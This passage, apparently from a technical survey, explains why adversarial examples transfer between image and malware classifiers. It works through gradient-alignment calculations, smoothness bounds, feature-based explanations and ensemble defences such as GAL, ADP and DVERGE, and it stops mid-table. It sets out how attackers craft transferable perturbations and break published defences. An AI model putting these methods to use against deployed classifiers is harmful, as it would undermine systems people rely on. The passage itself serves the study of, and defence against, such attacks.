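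The correlation was much weaker for poisoning attacks, in which the attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. It was 0.31 for both digits and faces. In some cases a transferred poisoning attack did more damage than a white-box one, which should be impossible under the first-order formula because R can't exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues suggest that the search on the target got stuck at a poor solution, and that a smoother source led the attacker to a better one. Something similar may have happened in Klause and Bunzel's experiments, where most attacks succeeded more often after transfer than before.

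Random forests have no gradients, so the calculation doesn't apply to them, but they were still easy targets in the digit experiment, with error rates of around 50% even at the smallest limit. One tree the researchers examined chose between eight and nine by checking whether a certain pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes nearly every pixel will cross many thresholds like this one, whatever its source. This probably also explains why random forests were so much weaker than neural networks in Katzir and Elovici's digit experiment. The malware attack, which changed at most 30 of 5,000 features, caused the forests to misclassify no more than 15% of the attacked apps.

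### A correlation of 0.05

An alignment of 0.2 or 0.3 is low, but in a large picture even 0.05 can be enough for an attack to transfer. Suppose two linear models, A and B, each score a 224 by 224 colour picture with a weighted sum of its 150,528 values. Each model's weights follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The two models' weights for the same value have a correlation of only 0.05, so they have the same sign about 51.6% of the time.

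An attacker builds a sign-gradient step on A, so every value moves up or down by ε in the direction that hurts A. The average size of a Gaussian weight is σ · √(2/π), or about 0.8σ. All the changes push A's score the same way, so the total is

150,528 · ε · 0.798σ ≈ 120,100 εσ

Slightly more of these changes push B's score the right way than the wrong way, and on average the total is 5% as large, or about 6,000 εσ. If the attacker moved each value up or down at random, the typical total (its standard deviation) would be only √150,528 · εσ ≈ 388 εσ, because it grows with the square root of the number of values.

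| Step of the same size | Push on B's score |
|---|---|
| Random | 388 εσ |
| Built on A | 6,000 εσ |
| Built on B | 120,100 εσ |

The transferred step moves B about 15 times as far as a typical random step, but only 5% as far as a step built on B itself. The advantage over a random step grows with the number of values in the picture. For n values and correlation ρ, the transferred step moves B ρ · √(2n/π) times as far as a random one. On a 784-pixel handwritten digit, the same correlation of 0.05 would give a ratio of only 1.1, and the transferred attack would be hard to tell from noise.

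Whether B changes its answer depends on how far ahead the correct answer is. Suppose the average weight has size 0.01 and B's score has to move by 2 before the label changes. An attack built on B then needs an ε of about 0.0013 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a third of the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. An attack built on A needs 20 times as much, about 0.027, or 7 of those steps. Random noise would typically need more than 100 steps, which would ruin the picture.

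Many experiments, including the comparison of 69 classifiers by Hwang and colleagues, allow 8 steps. At that limit, every attack built on A would fool B on pictures like this one, so the transfer rate would be close to 100% even though the two models' weights have almost nothing in common. A high transfer rate therefore doesn't show that two models are alike overall, because the attack can add up a slight shared tendency over a huge number of pixels.

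The example is simpler than real networks because both models are exactly linear and the weights for different pixels are independent. This independence keeps the total push close to its average. In real networks, neighbouring pixels tend to have related gradients, so the push would vary more from one pair of models to another.

### Bounds for curved losses

A curved loss has a gradient that changes from point to point. A loss is β-smooth if its gradient never changes by more than β for each unit of distance. A smaller β means a smoother loss, and β is 0 for a linear one. The first-order calculation is then wrong by at most βε²/2, so a transferred attack raises the target's loss by at least

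ε · ‖g_T‖ · R − βε²/2

This is positive only if ε is less than 2 · ‖g_T‖ · R / β. With an alignment of 0.05, the range of changes guaranteed to work is a twentieth as wide as for a white-box attack. But a weakly aligned attack needs a larger change than a white-box attack to have the same effect, so the straight-line calculation gives the weakest guarantee for the attacks that need the largest changes.

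*TRS* (2021), named after its method for training groups of networks, uses this kind of reasoning to bound the probability of transfer. The theorems below cover targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label t. An attack counts as transferred if both models label the original picture correctly and the altered picture t. The source model F and the target model G are both β-smooth, and the change to the picture has Euclidean length at most ε.

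The upper bound is

Pr(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εB · (1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²)

Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the two models' average losses on ordinary data, and B is the maximum length of either model's gradient. S_max is the highest alignment between the models at any input and for any label. ℓ_min is the lowest loss of either model for label t on any unaltered input. The theorem holds only if the denominator is positive, so the changes must be small and both models must assign t a very low probability on every unaltered input. Read literally, this rules out genuine pictures of t.

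Suppose, for illustration, that both average losses are 0.1, ℓ_min is 5, εB is 2 and βε² is 0.25. If the two models' gradients are perfectly aligned at some input, the probability of transfer is at most 27%. If the angle between them is never less than 90°, the limit drops to 15%. But if the models are also less smooth, so that βε² is 1, the limit rises to 34%, which is higher than the 27% for the smoother models with aligned gradients.

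The bound stays well above zero when the gradients are at right angles, even though the first-order calculation predicts no transfer when R is 0, because the theorem also covers attacks built with both models in mind. The term √((1 + S_max)/2) is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. An attacker who knows two models with right-angled gradients can step halfway between them, at 45 degrees to each, and still get 71% of the white-box effect on both. Low alignment therefore protects the second model from an attack copied from the first, but gives much less protection against an attacker who can study both. At the bank that requires two models to approve a claim, a fraudster with access to both would aim for one document that fools them together.

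The lower bound is more complicated:

Pr(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)] / (c_G + ε) − [ε(1 − α) / (c_G + ε)] · √(2 − 2S_min)

In this formula, α is the attack's maximum failure rate on the source, η_F and η_G are the models' error rates on ordinary pictures, and S_min is their lowest alignment at any input. Both c_F and c_G are based on a model's lowest loss for any label after the attack minus its loss for t before the attack. For F, we add βε²/2 to this difference and divide by the length of F's gradient, and c_F is the largest result over all inputs. For G, we subtract βε²/2 instead and divide by the length of G's gradient, and c_G is the smallest result.

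*TRS* interprets this as a bound of the form C − k · √(1 − S_min), so guaranteed transfer rises with alignment. A less smooth model lowers C and raises k, which weakens the guarantee. The bound is qualitatively right but very loose, so it is more useful for showing which properties matter than for predicting a transfer rate. For example, if two identical models make no ordinary errors and an attack always works, the true transfer rate is 100%. With α and both error rates at 0 and S_min at 1, the formula reduces to 1 − (c_F + ε)/(c_G + ε). Since c_F can't be smaller than c_G when the models are identical, the guaranteed rate is zero or less (provided that c_G + ε is positive).

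Both bounds depend on smoothness because a gradient describes a model only at a point. Two zigzagging decision boundaries can be at right angles almost everywhere and still run so close together that nearly any change that crosses one also crosses the other. Attacks would then transfer between the models despite the low cosine similarity of their gradients. The gradients of smooth models can't turn so sharply, so a low cosine similarity is much better evidence of low transfer.

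### Why alignment fades during an attack

The first-order calculation uses gradients at the original picture. PGD and similar attacks change the picture in steps and recompute the source's gradient at each one, and the two models' gradients may not align on the changed picture. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, measured alignment throughout such attacks on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks. After the first few steps, the source's and target's gradients grew steadily less alike.

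Li and colleagues looked for the cause by splitting the gradient into parts. One part depends on how wrong the model currently is. For the usual classification loss, it equals p − y, where p lists the model's probabilities for each label and y is a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. Suppose that after ten steps the source gives a panda picture a 5% chance of being a panda and a 90% chance of being a gibbon. Its p − y is −0.95 for panda and +0.90 for gibbon, so the next step mostly pushes from panda towards gibbon. The target may still give panda a 90% chance, with bear the next most likely label, so a push towards bear would increase its error most. Each further step makes the source more wrong, mostly in ways specific to that model, and can widen the disagreement between the two.

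The gradient also depends on which of the network's internal units are on. Many networks use units that output zero unless their input is positive, and a unit that is off passes no gradient back. A change to the picture can turn on different units in the two models. This fits the earlier finding that the straight path from a picture to its adversarial version crosses many linear pieces of a network.

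Li and colleagues then ran the attack on the source while replacing either its p − y or its pattern of active units with the target's. Both swaps made the attacks transfer much better. Replacing p − y seemed to help more in the early steps, and replacing the pattern of units helped slightly more by the end. An attacker couldn't normally do this, because it requires access to the target. But it is stronger evidence about what affects transfer than a correlation is, because Li and colleagues changed one component of the gradient, whereas Demontis and colleagues compared models that differed in many ways at once.

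Their attack needs no such access. At each step it computes the gradient as if the change had affected the source network's middle layer less than it really did, so the source behaves as if it were less fooled. The source's gradient then stays closer to the target's, especially after the first 20 steps. By step 100, the success rate on the target was 4 percentage points higher than with the ordinary attack.

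Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Aligned Attacks via a Few Queries*, also tried to correct p − y, using fewer than ten queries to the target to make this part of the source's gradient match the target's. Their success rate was 16.1% higher than that of earlier attacks when the perturbation's Euclidean length was limited, and 31.3% higher when the change to each pixel was limited. The earlier attacks also queried the target but differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better alignment.

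### Sharp and flat maxima

If an attack runs for long enough, it may reach a local maximum, where no small change raises the source's loss further. The source's gradient is then zero (unless the limit on the change stops the attack first), so alignment is undefined. Transfer then depends on the shape of the loss around that point.

Suppose the target's loss has the same peaks as the source's, but shifted slightly. Near a peak, the loss falls by about hd²/2 at distance d, where h is the peak's curvature. If the source has a sharp peak with a loss of 5 and h = 200, and a flat one with a loss of 3 and h = 2, an attack that maximises the source's loss will end up at the sharp peak. If the target's peaks are shifted by 0.2, the target's loss at the source's sharp peak is only 1, whereas at the source's flat peak it would have been 2.96. The attack has overfitted to the source, much as a model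 can overfit to its training data.

Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, found a simple way to make a source flatter. They took an ImageNet classifier and trained it a little further, for one pass through the data, to match the probabilities given by a second, independently trained network. Attacks on the adjusted source transferred better to other models, and this held for a wide range of attack methods. (The "alignment" in the title refers to the models' outputs, not their gradients.)

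Ma and colleagues plotted the loss around one image, with the original attack on a sharp peak and the new one on a flatter surface. They chose this image because only the new attack had transferred, so it illustrates the idea but does not test it. They also measured the average length of the source model's gradients on 1,000 images. For ResNet50, the average fell from 0.056 to 0.032 on clean images and from 0.453 to 0.171 on attacked ones. It fell by similar or larger proportions for a transformer.

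This shows that the whole loss surface became smoother, but it doesn't fully explain why transfer improved. The length of the source's gradient cancels out of the first-order formula, so shorter gradients alone shouldn't help. Smoothness has to help by making the attack's direction less dependent on quirks of the source. The extra training also brought the source's answers closer to another network's, which could have improved transfer even without smoothing.

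A smooth source model therefore tends to produce attacks that work on other models, while a smooth target model tends to have small gradients and be harder to break. When both models are smooth, the alignment of their gradients matters more. Attacks should transfer well if the gradients point the same way and poorly if they are nearly perpendicular.

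## Why separately trained models share adversarial directions

Gradient alignment explains how an attack transfers between models, but not why separately trained models have aligned gradients. Most explanations attribute the alignment to the training data and task the models share.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a 2018 talk by Goodfellow, gives the simplest case. Two logistic regression models trained on different sets of digits to tell handwritten 3s from 7s ended up with similar weights, and therefore similar input gradients. Large networks need a different explanation. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that networks trained on ImageNet don't have similar weights, so any similarity between them has to be in the functions they compute.

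*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) analyses a case in which the data alone determine the gradient's direction. Inputs from the two classes are Gaussian, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The most likely class for an input x is then the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so any model that learns the task well has a gradient along Σ⁻¹μ.

Suppose each input consists of two independent measurements. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Dividing each measurement's mean in the first class by its variance gives weights of 1 and 250. An average input from the first class then scores 1 + 25 = 26. Lowering the second measurement alone by slightly more than 0.104 makes the score negative, while the first alone would have to fall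 by more than 26. Two models trained on separate samples will both rely on the second measurement because it predicts the class far better, so both will be easy to fool by changing it.

### How close the decision boundaries are

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tested whether different models have decision boundaries in similar places. They started from a handwritten digit and moved in a straight line until a model's answer changed, using three directions: towards the nearest digit of another class, along an adversarial direction, and towards a random image. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the digit in all three directions. For example, in the direction of the nearest digit of another class, logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units from the starting digit, and the other models'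 boundaries were within 1 unit of logistic regression's.

Along the adversarial direction, a neural network's decision boundary was 1.64 units from the digit on average, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 units from the first. When the second network had been trained on adversarial examples, the gap grew to 0.63. In that case, an attacker would need about 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27 units to fool both, and the attack used a perturbation of 5 units. The gaps were much larger when the source model was a support vector machine, and Tramèr and colleagues attributed this to how they had implemented it.

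An attack of length 5, spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, changes each pixel by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easy to see. A step that large could cross both boundaries even if they were only roughly in the same place.

The researchers also estimated how many different directions would work for a given digit. Let g be the source's input gradient and γ the rise in loss needed to change its answer. If the loss is roughly linear, a step of length ε works when the cosine of its angle with g is at least

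α = γ / (ε · ‖g‖)

The squared cosines between g and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of those directions can have a cosine of α or more with g. If a fifth of the gradient step's effect is enough to fool the model, α is 1/5 and there can be up to 25 such directions.

For two fully connected networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the source model, 25 of which also fooled the target. Random steps of length 5 within the space these directions span fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, only 15 directions worked on the source and 2 on the target. The figure of 25 shared dimensions therefore applies only to one pair of models and one attack size. By the formula above, doubling ε would quadruple the number of directions that work on the source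 for the same models.

### An attack built without a source model

If the data cause the shared weakness, it should be possible to build an attack from the data alone. Tramèr and colleagues did this for 3s and 7s by computing the average picture of each class and moving every digit towards the other class's average:

r = −ε · y · δ / ‖δ‖, where δ = ½ · (mean of class +1 − mean of class −1)

Here y is the digit's class, +1 or −1. After a shift with ε = 4, a person could still read the digits easily, although some showed a faint trace of the other digit.

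| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Deep network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

All four digit models were vulnerable to an attack based on the difference between class averages, which didn't use any of the models. The same approach worked for Android malware, where changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 features cut a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%. The convolutional network was much less vulnerable than the other digit models, so the difference between class averages seems to be only part of what models share.

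Tramèr and colleagues then constructed a task on which attacks stop transferring. They trained two models to distinguish pictures of 3s from 7s. One was linear, and the other was quadratic, so it could also use the products of pairs of pixels. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of attacks transferred between them. Next, they altered two pixels in the centre of every picture. The two pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s, so their product identified the digit perfectly. A linear model can't compute that product, so it ignored the two pixels and still relied on the digit's shape, while the quadratic model relied on the product.

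Both models were still easy to fool, but the attack that worked on each one failed on the other. Altering the shape in the usual way fooled the linear model, and altering the signs of the two centre pixels fooled the quadratic model. Two models can therefore be accurate and easy to fool on the same task without being vulnerable to the same attack, provided they rely on different patterns. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether this happens with any natural dataset.

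### A theorem about classifiers that rarely disagree

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove that two classifiers must share adversarial perturbations if they almost always give the same answer. The proof assumes a particular source of pictures. A random process draws a list z of d numbers, each from a standard normal distribution, and a function g turns the list into a picture. The function has to be smooth, which means that a small change to z makes only a small change to the picture:

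‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖)

where ω is an increasing function that takes small values for small distances.

Let f and h be classifiers that disagree on at most a share δ of these pictures, and suppose that f puts no more than ½ − δ of all pictures in any one class. Then, for a random picture, the probability that some single change no longer than η alters both classifiers' answers is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)² / 2) − 2δ

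For example, suppose the classifiers disagree on 5% of pictures and ω(t) = t, so the picture never changes by more than z does. Then changes of length 2 alter both classifiers' answers on at least 73% of pictures, and changes of length 3 on at least 89%. If z contains 100 numbers, the z for a typical picture has a length of about 10.

The proof uses the fact that, under a normal distribution, any region containing at least half of the probability lies within a short distance of almost all the rest. For any class, the pictures that neither classifier puts in that class make up at least half of the total. So from most pictures that both classifiers label as a 3, a short move in z leads to a picture that neither labels as a 3. The difference between the two pictures is the shared perturbation.

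The theorem guarantees that a shared perturbation exists, but an attack on one of the models may not find it. With the linear and quadratic models above, neither attack transferred by itself, but a change that combined both attacks fooled both models. The shared perturbation must also change the models' answers, but it need not make them wrong. If h is a perfect labeller, the perturbation changes the correct answer too, so it may turn a real 3 into a real 7.

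The perturbations guaranteed to exist are also far larger than the ones attackers use. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that any single classifier can be fooled on at least a quarter of pictures by changes a tenth the size of the picture, with both measured as vectors of pixel values. On the most fragile quarter of pictures, two ordinary networks failed after changes of about 0.02% of the picture's size. The guarantee for two classifiers is weaker than for one, so it can't explain why such small changes transfer.

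Classifiers can share adversarial perturbations and still disagree often, so the converse of the theorem is false. For example, swapping the labels of a two-label classifier produces a second classifier that disagrees with the first on every picture, but any change to a picture that alters one model's answer also alters the other's.

The same happens with a less contrived pair, where f depends only on the sign of the first number in z and h only on the sign of the second. They disagree on half of all pictures, but an attacker can flip both answers by moving the two numbers past zero. With ω(t) = t, this takes a change of no more than 2 for about 86% of pictures. Whether one perturbation flips both models depends on where their answers change near a picture, not on whether those answers agree. Evidence that models share exploits therefore doesn't show that they make the same natural errors.

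### Learning from mislabelled pictures

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do help to predict the label. They define a feature f as any function that turns a picture into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each picture:

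E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. Fine detail may be one example, since Zhang and colleagues note that it correlates with what a picture shows even though people hardly notice it. But fine detail can't be the whole explanation, because networks are also vulnerable to changes in coarser patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes contain useful features by training networks on pictures that appeared to have the wrong labels. They took each training picture, chose a new label for it and altered the picture slightly until a trained network gave it that label. A picture of a dog might go into the new training set as a "cat", although a person would still see a dog. In one version they chose the new label at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a "cat". They trained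 networks from scratch on these sets and tested them on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from what people can see would label real dogs as cats, so the second network's correct answers must come from what it learned from the tiny changes. A pattern that the first network associated with cats must therefore also occur in real pictures of cats.

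This could explain why attacks transfer. If such patterns belong to the data, separately trained models will tend to learn the same ones, and an attack that changes them will fool several models. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each on a fixed-rule set of altered pictures made with a ResNet-50, then measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained versions of the same designs. The attacks more often fooled the designs that learned more from the altered pictures. But this is a correlation across only five designs, and both results could reflect some other similarity to ResNet-50.

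The alterations might also contain faint traces of features that people can see. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. This leakage is less of a problem in the fixed-rule version, where the most visible features point to the wrong answer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions the distinction between robust and non-robust features, arguing that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones.

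### Attacks that fool only one network

Not every adversarial example uses a shared pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built some that fool one network and almost no others. He trained a target for the attack, f, and ten other networks with the same design but different random starting weights. At each step, the attack moved the picture so as to lower

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

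where L is the loss, t the wrong label the attacker wants, y the correct label and fᵢ one of the ten other networks. The attack thus pushed f towards the wrong answer while keeping the other ten on the right one. Nakkiran then tried the finished pictures on a new network that had played no part in the attack.

| Attack and limit | Fools the source | Gives the same wrong label on a new network |
|---|---|---|
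| PGD, limit on each pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, limit on each pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, limit on Euclidean length | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, limit on Euclidean length | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Avoiding the adversarial directions of ten networks was enough to avoid those of an eleventh. The overlap therefore seems to be general to networks of this design trained on this data, rather than a coincidence between two particular networks.

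The new examples also contained little that another network could learn from. Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment, with every label moved to the next category. With ordinary PGD and a limit on each pixel, the resulting network correctly labeled 23.7% of unaltered test pictures. With his attack, it correctly labeled only 2.5% and chose the next category 76% of the time, as a network would if it had learned from the visible contents.

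In a published reply, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that Nakkiran's examples fitted their trend because they barely transferred and taught a new network little. This seems right, and the two results make a better case for the link than the five designs did. The results also show that a low transfer rate is weak evidence that two models have little in common, because the same kind of network, with the same limit on the change, gave a rate of 52.1% or 0.8% depending on how the attacker searched.

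Nakkiran's objection to the definition of a non-robust feature is harder to answer. He argues that for every robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that has the same values on all the data and differs only on other inputs. Every dataset would then have non-robust features, so we could learn nothing about a dataset from the fact that it has them. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits some artificial features of this kind, but argue that if the attacks had changed only those features, networks couldn't have learned from the altered pictures.

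He also gives an example in which the fragility comes from training. The task is to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A network trained on 10,000 pictures until it had memorised the wrong labels could be fooled on almost every test picture by changes of 0.01. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was still robust. A network trained on a different sample would memorise different mistakes, so there is little reason to expect such weaknesses to transfer.

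### The same wrong answer or a different one

If a transferred attack works by adding a pattern that both models associate with frogs, both should label the image "frog". Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, therefore distinguish between a "same mistake", in which the target model gives the source model's wrong label, and a "different mistake", in which it gives another wrong label. Same mistakes were more common, but different mistakes made up a non-trivial portion. Similarly, Katzir and Elovici found that about a third of successful transfers on photographs produced a different wrong label.

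Waseda and colleagues argue that models make different mistakes on the same adversarial example when they use the same non-robust features differently. For example, a texture might be common in pictures of both frogs and lizards. One network might treat it mainly as a sign of a frog, while another might combine it with the green background and classify the image as a lizard. Changing the texture would fool both networks but lead them to different wrong labels.

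When two models make the same mistake, how strongly this suggests a common pattern depends on the categories. With ten categories and every wrong label equally likely, two models that err independently would give the same wrong label about one time in nine. But models confuse cats with dogs much more often than cats with lorries, so their mistakes will match more often than one time in nine even without a common pattern. When there are only two possible answers, as when a bank approves or rejects a claim, every transferred mistake is the same mistake, so distinguishing same from different mistakes provides no information.

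### Features packed into overlapping directions

A newer explanation is based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Each feature then interferes slightly with the others, so an attacker can change several features a little and make their combined interference look like a feature that isn't there.

Suppose a network stores five features as evenly spaced directions in two dimensions. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, while directions two places apart have a cosine of −0.81. If feature 1 lies between features 2 and 5, raising features 2 and 5 by 0.1 each raises the network's reading of feature 1 by 0.06. Suppose a second network stores the same features in a different order, with feature 1 between features 3 and 4. The same change lowers its reading of feature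 1 by 0.16, so the attack on the first network makes the second less likely to detect feature 1 by mistake.

On this account, attacks should transfer between networks that arrange their features in similar ways, and representing the same features isn't enough. Separately trained networks will often share an arrangement if it depends mostly on which features occur together in the data. If it depends mostly on the random starting weights, attacks that rely on interference should transfer poorly even between networks of the same design. Networks that fit more features into the same space should also be easier to attack, because they have more interference to exploit.

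In the superposition account, unlike that of Ilyas and colleagues, the features the attacker changes need not help to predict the label. Interference alone therefore seems less able to explain how networks trained on the altered pictures learned to recognise real cats. Both effects could operate in the same attack, with useful patterns transferring widely and interference transferring only between networks that store features in similar ways.

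### When the training data overlap less

If shared weaknesses come from the training data, models with less of that data in common should share fewer weaknesses. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, tested this by training source and target networks on halves of the same datasets. They varied how many categories the two networks shared and how many training pictures they shared within those categories. They measured an attack's success by the drop in the target's accuracy, then calculated how that drop correlated with each kind of overlap.

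| Dataset | Correlation with shared categories | Correlation with shared pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 categories of clothing) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 categories) | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Two of the correlations are negative, and Richards and colleagues say they have no theory to explain this. On CIFAR-10, attacks worked better when the networks shared no training images than when they shared all of them. Results also varied more between repeated runs when the networks had few categories in common. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, nearly ten times Nakkiran's limit if the scale is the same. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from damage that random noise would also cause.

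The attack itself caused part of the irregular effect of the categories. The easiest way to fool the source on a picture of a dog may be to make it answer with another breed, but that change will transfer less well to a target that doesn't have that category. Richards and colleagues reduced the problem by hiding a random selection of the source's outputs and averaging the resulting changes. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the number of shared categories then made little difference, and attacks succeeded more often as the networks shared more pictures.

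In these experiments, even networks that shared no training pictures were trained on pictures from the same dataset, so they could learn the same patterns from different examples, as the networks trained on separate halves of the handwritten digits did in 2013. Transfer between different kinds of data is a harder test. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, tested how well attacks on systems that recognise a person's activity from motion sensors transferred between people, positions on the body and datasets. Attacks that only had to cause some mistake usually transferred well, but those aiming for a particular wrong answer succeeded between 0% and 80% of the time. Transfer fell sharply as the source's and target's data became less alike.

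Transfer also depends on the training objective. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares networks trained with labels to networks trained in other ways, such as contrastive learning, which trains a network to match two altered versions of the same picture. Each network had a linear classifier added so that all of them could do the same task. Attacks hardly transferred between networks with different kinds of training, and non-robust features that were useful for one kind were not useful for the others. This suggests that the patterns Ilyas and colleagues found depend partly on the usual way of training classifiers, not only on the data. Someone who wants a second model that isn't vulnerable to the same exploit might therefore gain more from a different training objective than from a new sample of similar pictures, although the second model could still be just as easy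 to attack directly.

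## Ensembles trained so that attacks do not transfer

An ensemble combines the answers of several models, usually by averaging the probabilities they give to each label. If attacks transfer because the members share a weakness, members trained to resist attacks made on one another should fail more independently, and the ensemble should be harder to break. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tried several ways of training such ensembles, mostly on CIFAR-10. These experiments are a better test than comparing existing models, because the researchers lowered the transfer rate themselves and could see what else changed.

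### Turning the gradients apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, trained five networks together and penalised them for having aligned input gradients:

total loss = average classification loss + λ · log Σ exp(cos(g_a, g_b))

The sum runs over all pairs of members, and g_a and g_b are the input gradients of the two members in a pair, taken at the same image. The second term is the gradient-alignment loss (GAL). The exponential gives more weight to the most aligned pairs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

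The ensembles were tested with attacks built on a separately trained ensemble. When each pixel could change by at most 0.03 (about 8 steps on the 0–255 scale), five ResNet-20 networks trained to resist transfer had 50.0% accuracy under the most damaging attack, compared with 8.6% for an ordinary ensemble. The training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 88.9% to 84.0%. In an ensemble of mixed designs, it lowered that accuracy less, from 89.7% to 88.2%, but also gave less protection, raising accuracy under attack from 10.6% to 42.4%.

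Kariyappa and Qureshi didn't measure transfer between ensemble members. Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured this in *DVERGE* (2020) for three ResNet-20 networks trained with GAL, and found that more than 80% of attacks still transferred between two of the three.

The formula suggests a possible reason. Suppose two members' gradients have a cosine of 0.8 and the third points away from both, with a cosine of −0.95 to each. The penalty is log(e^0.8 + 2e^−0.95), or about 1.10. Three perpendicular gradients give log 3, which is also about 1.10. So the penalty treats two near-twins and an opposite as no worse than three unrelated models. (Its minimum is lower, at 0.60, with all three gradients 120 degrees apart, but training may not get there.)

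### Diverse predictions

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which works on the members' predictions instead of their gradients. It rewards the members for giving different probabilities to the wrong labels. For a picture of a cat, all members should rank "cat" first, but one might rank "dog" second and another "lorry". It would then be harder for an attack to push them all towards the same mistake.

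Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past thirteen published defences, including ADP, using adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence. Nearly all thirteen papers had already tried adaptive attacks, but often ones borrowed from work on an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude from ADP that attacks should be optimised in different ways, for example with more steps or more repetitions. *TRS* likewise notes that ADP fails against attacks that run until they converge.

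Much of ADP's apparent robustness therefore came from stopping the attack too early. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, 60% to 70% of attacks transferred between ADP members. They also noticed something odd about an eight-member ADP ensemble. At a limit of 0.02, it kept 4.9% accuracy against an attacker with full access but only 0.4% against transferred attacks. An attacker with full access could simply have used the transferred pictures, so the white-box attack was clearly not finding everything. (The transfer test also allowed more attempts per picture, which may explain part of the gap.)

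### Training on the other members' adversarial examples

DVERGE instead tries to make the members rely on different non-robust features. Take a picture of a lorry and an unrelated picture of a cat. The procedure alters the lorry slightly until one of the first member's internal layers responds almost as it does to the cat. A person still sees a lorry, and the other members learn to label the altered picture "lorry". Each member i is trained to minimise

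Σ over j ≠ i of L(f_i, x′_j, y_s)

where x′_j is a picture altered to mislead member j and y_s is the label of the picture before the alteration. The members take turns, so each keeps learning to resist the others' current weaknesses. None of them trains on attacks against itself, which is the main difference from adversarial training, where a model learns from adversarial examples built against it.

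With three ResNet-20 members and a limit of 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that broke one member also broke another. But Yang and colleagues had picked the training setting with the lowest transfer, and the method was less reliable in larger ensembles. With the same setting and five members, 79% of attacks on the second member fooled the fourth, and 48% of attacks on the fourth fooled the second.

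They also measured the accuracy of whole three-member ensembles. In the transfer test, an ensemble got credit for a picture only if it correctly labelled all 30 adversarial versions of it, which were made by attacking ordinary ensembles.

| Training method | Unaltered pictures | Transferred attacks, limit 0.03 | White-box attack, limit 0.01 | White-box attack, limit 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
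| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 0% |
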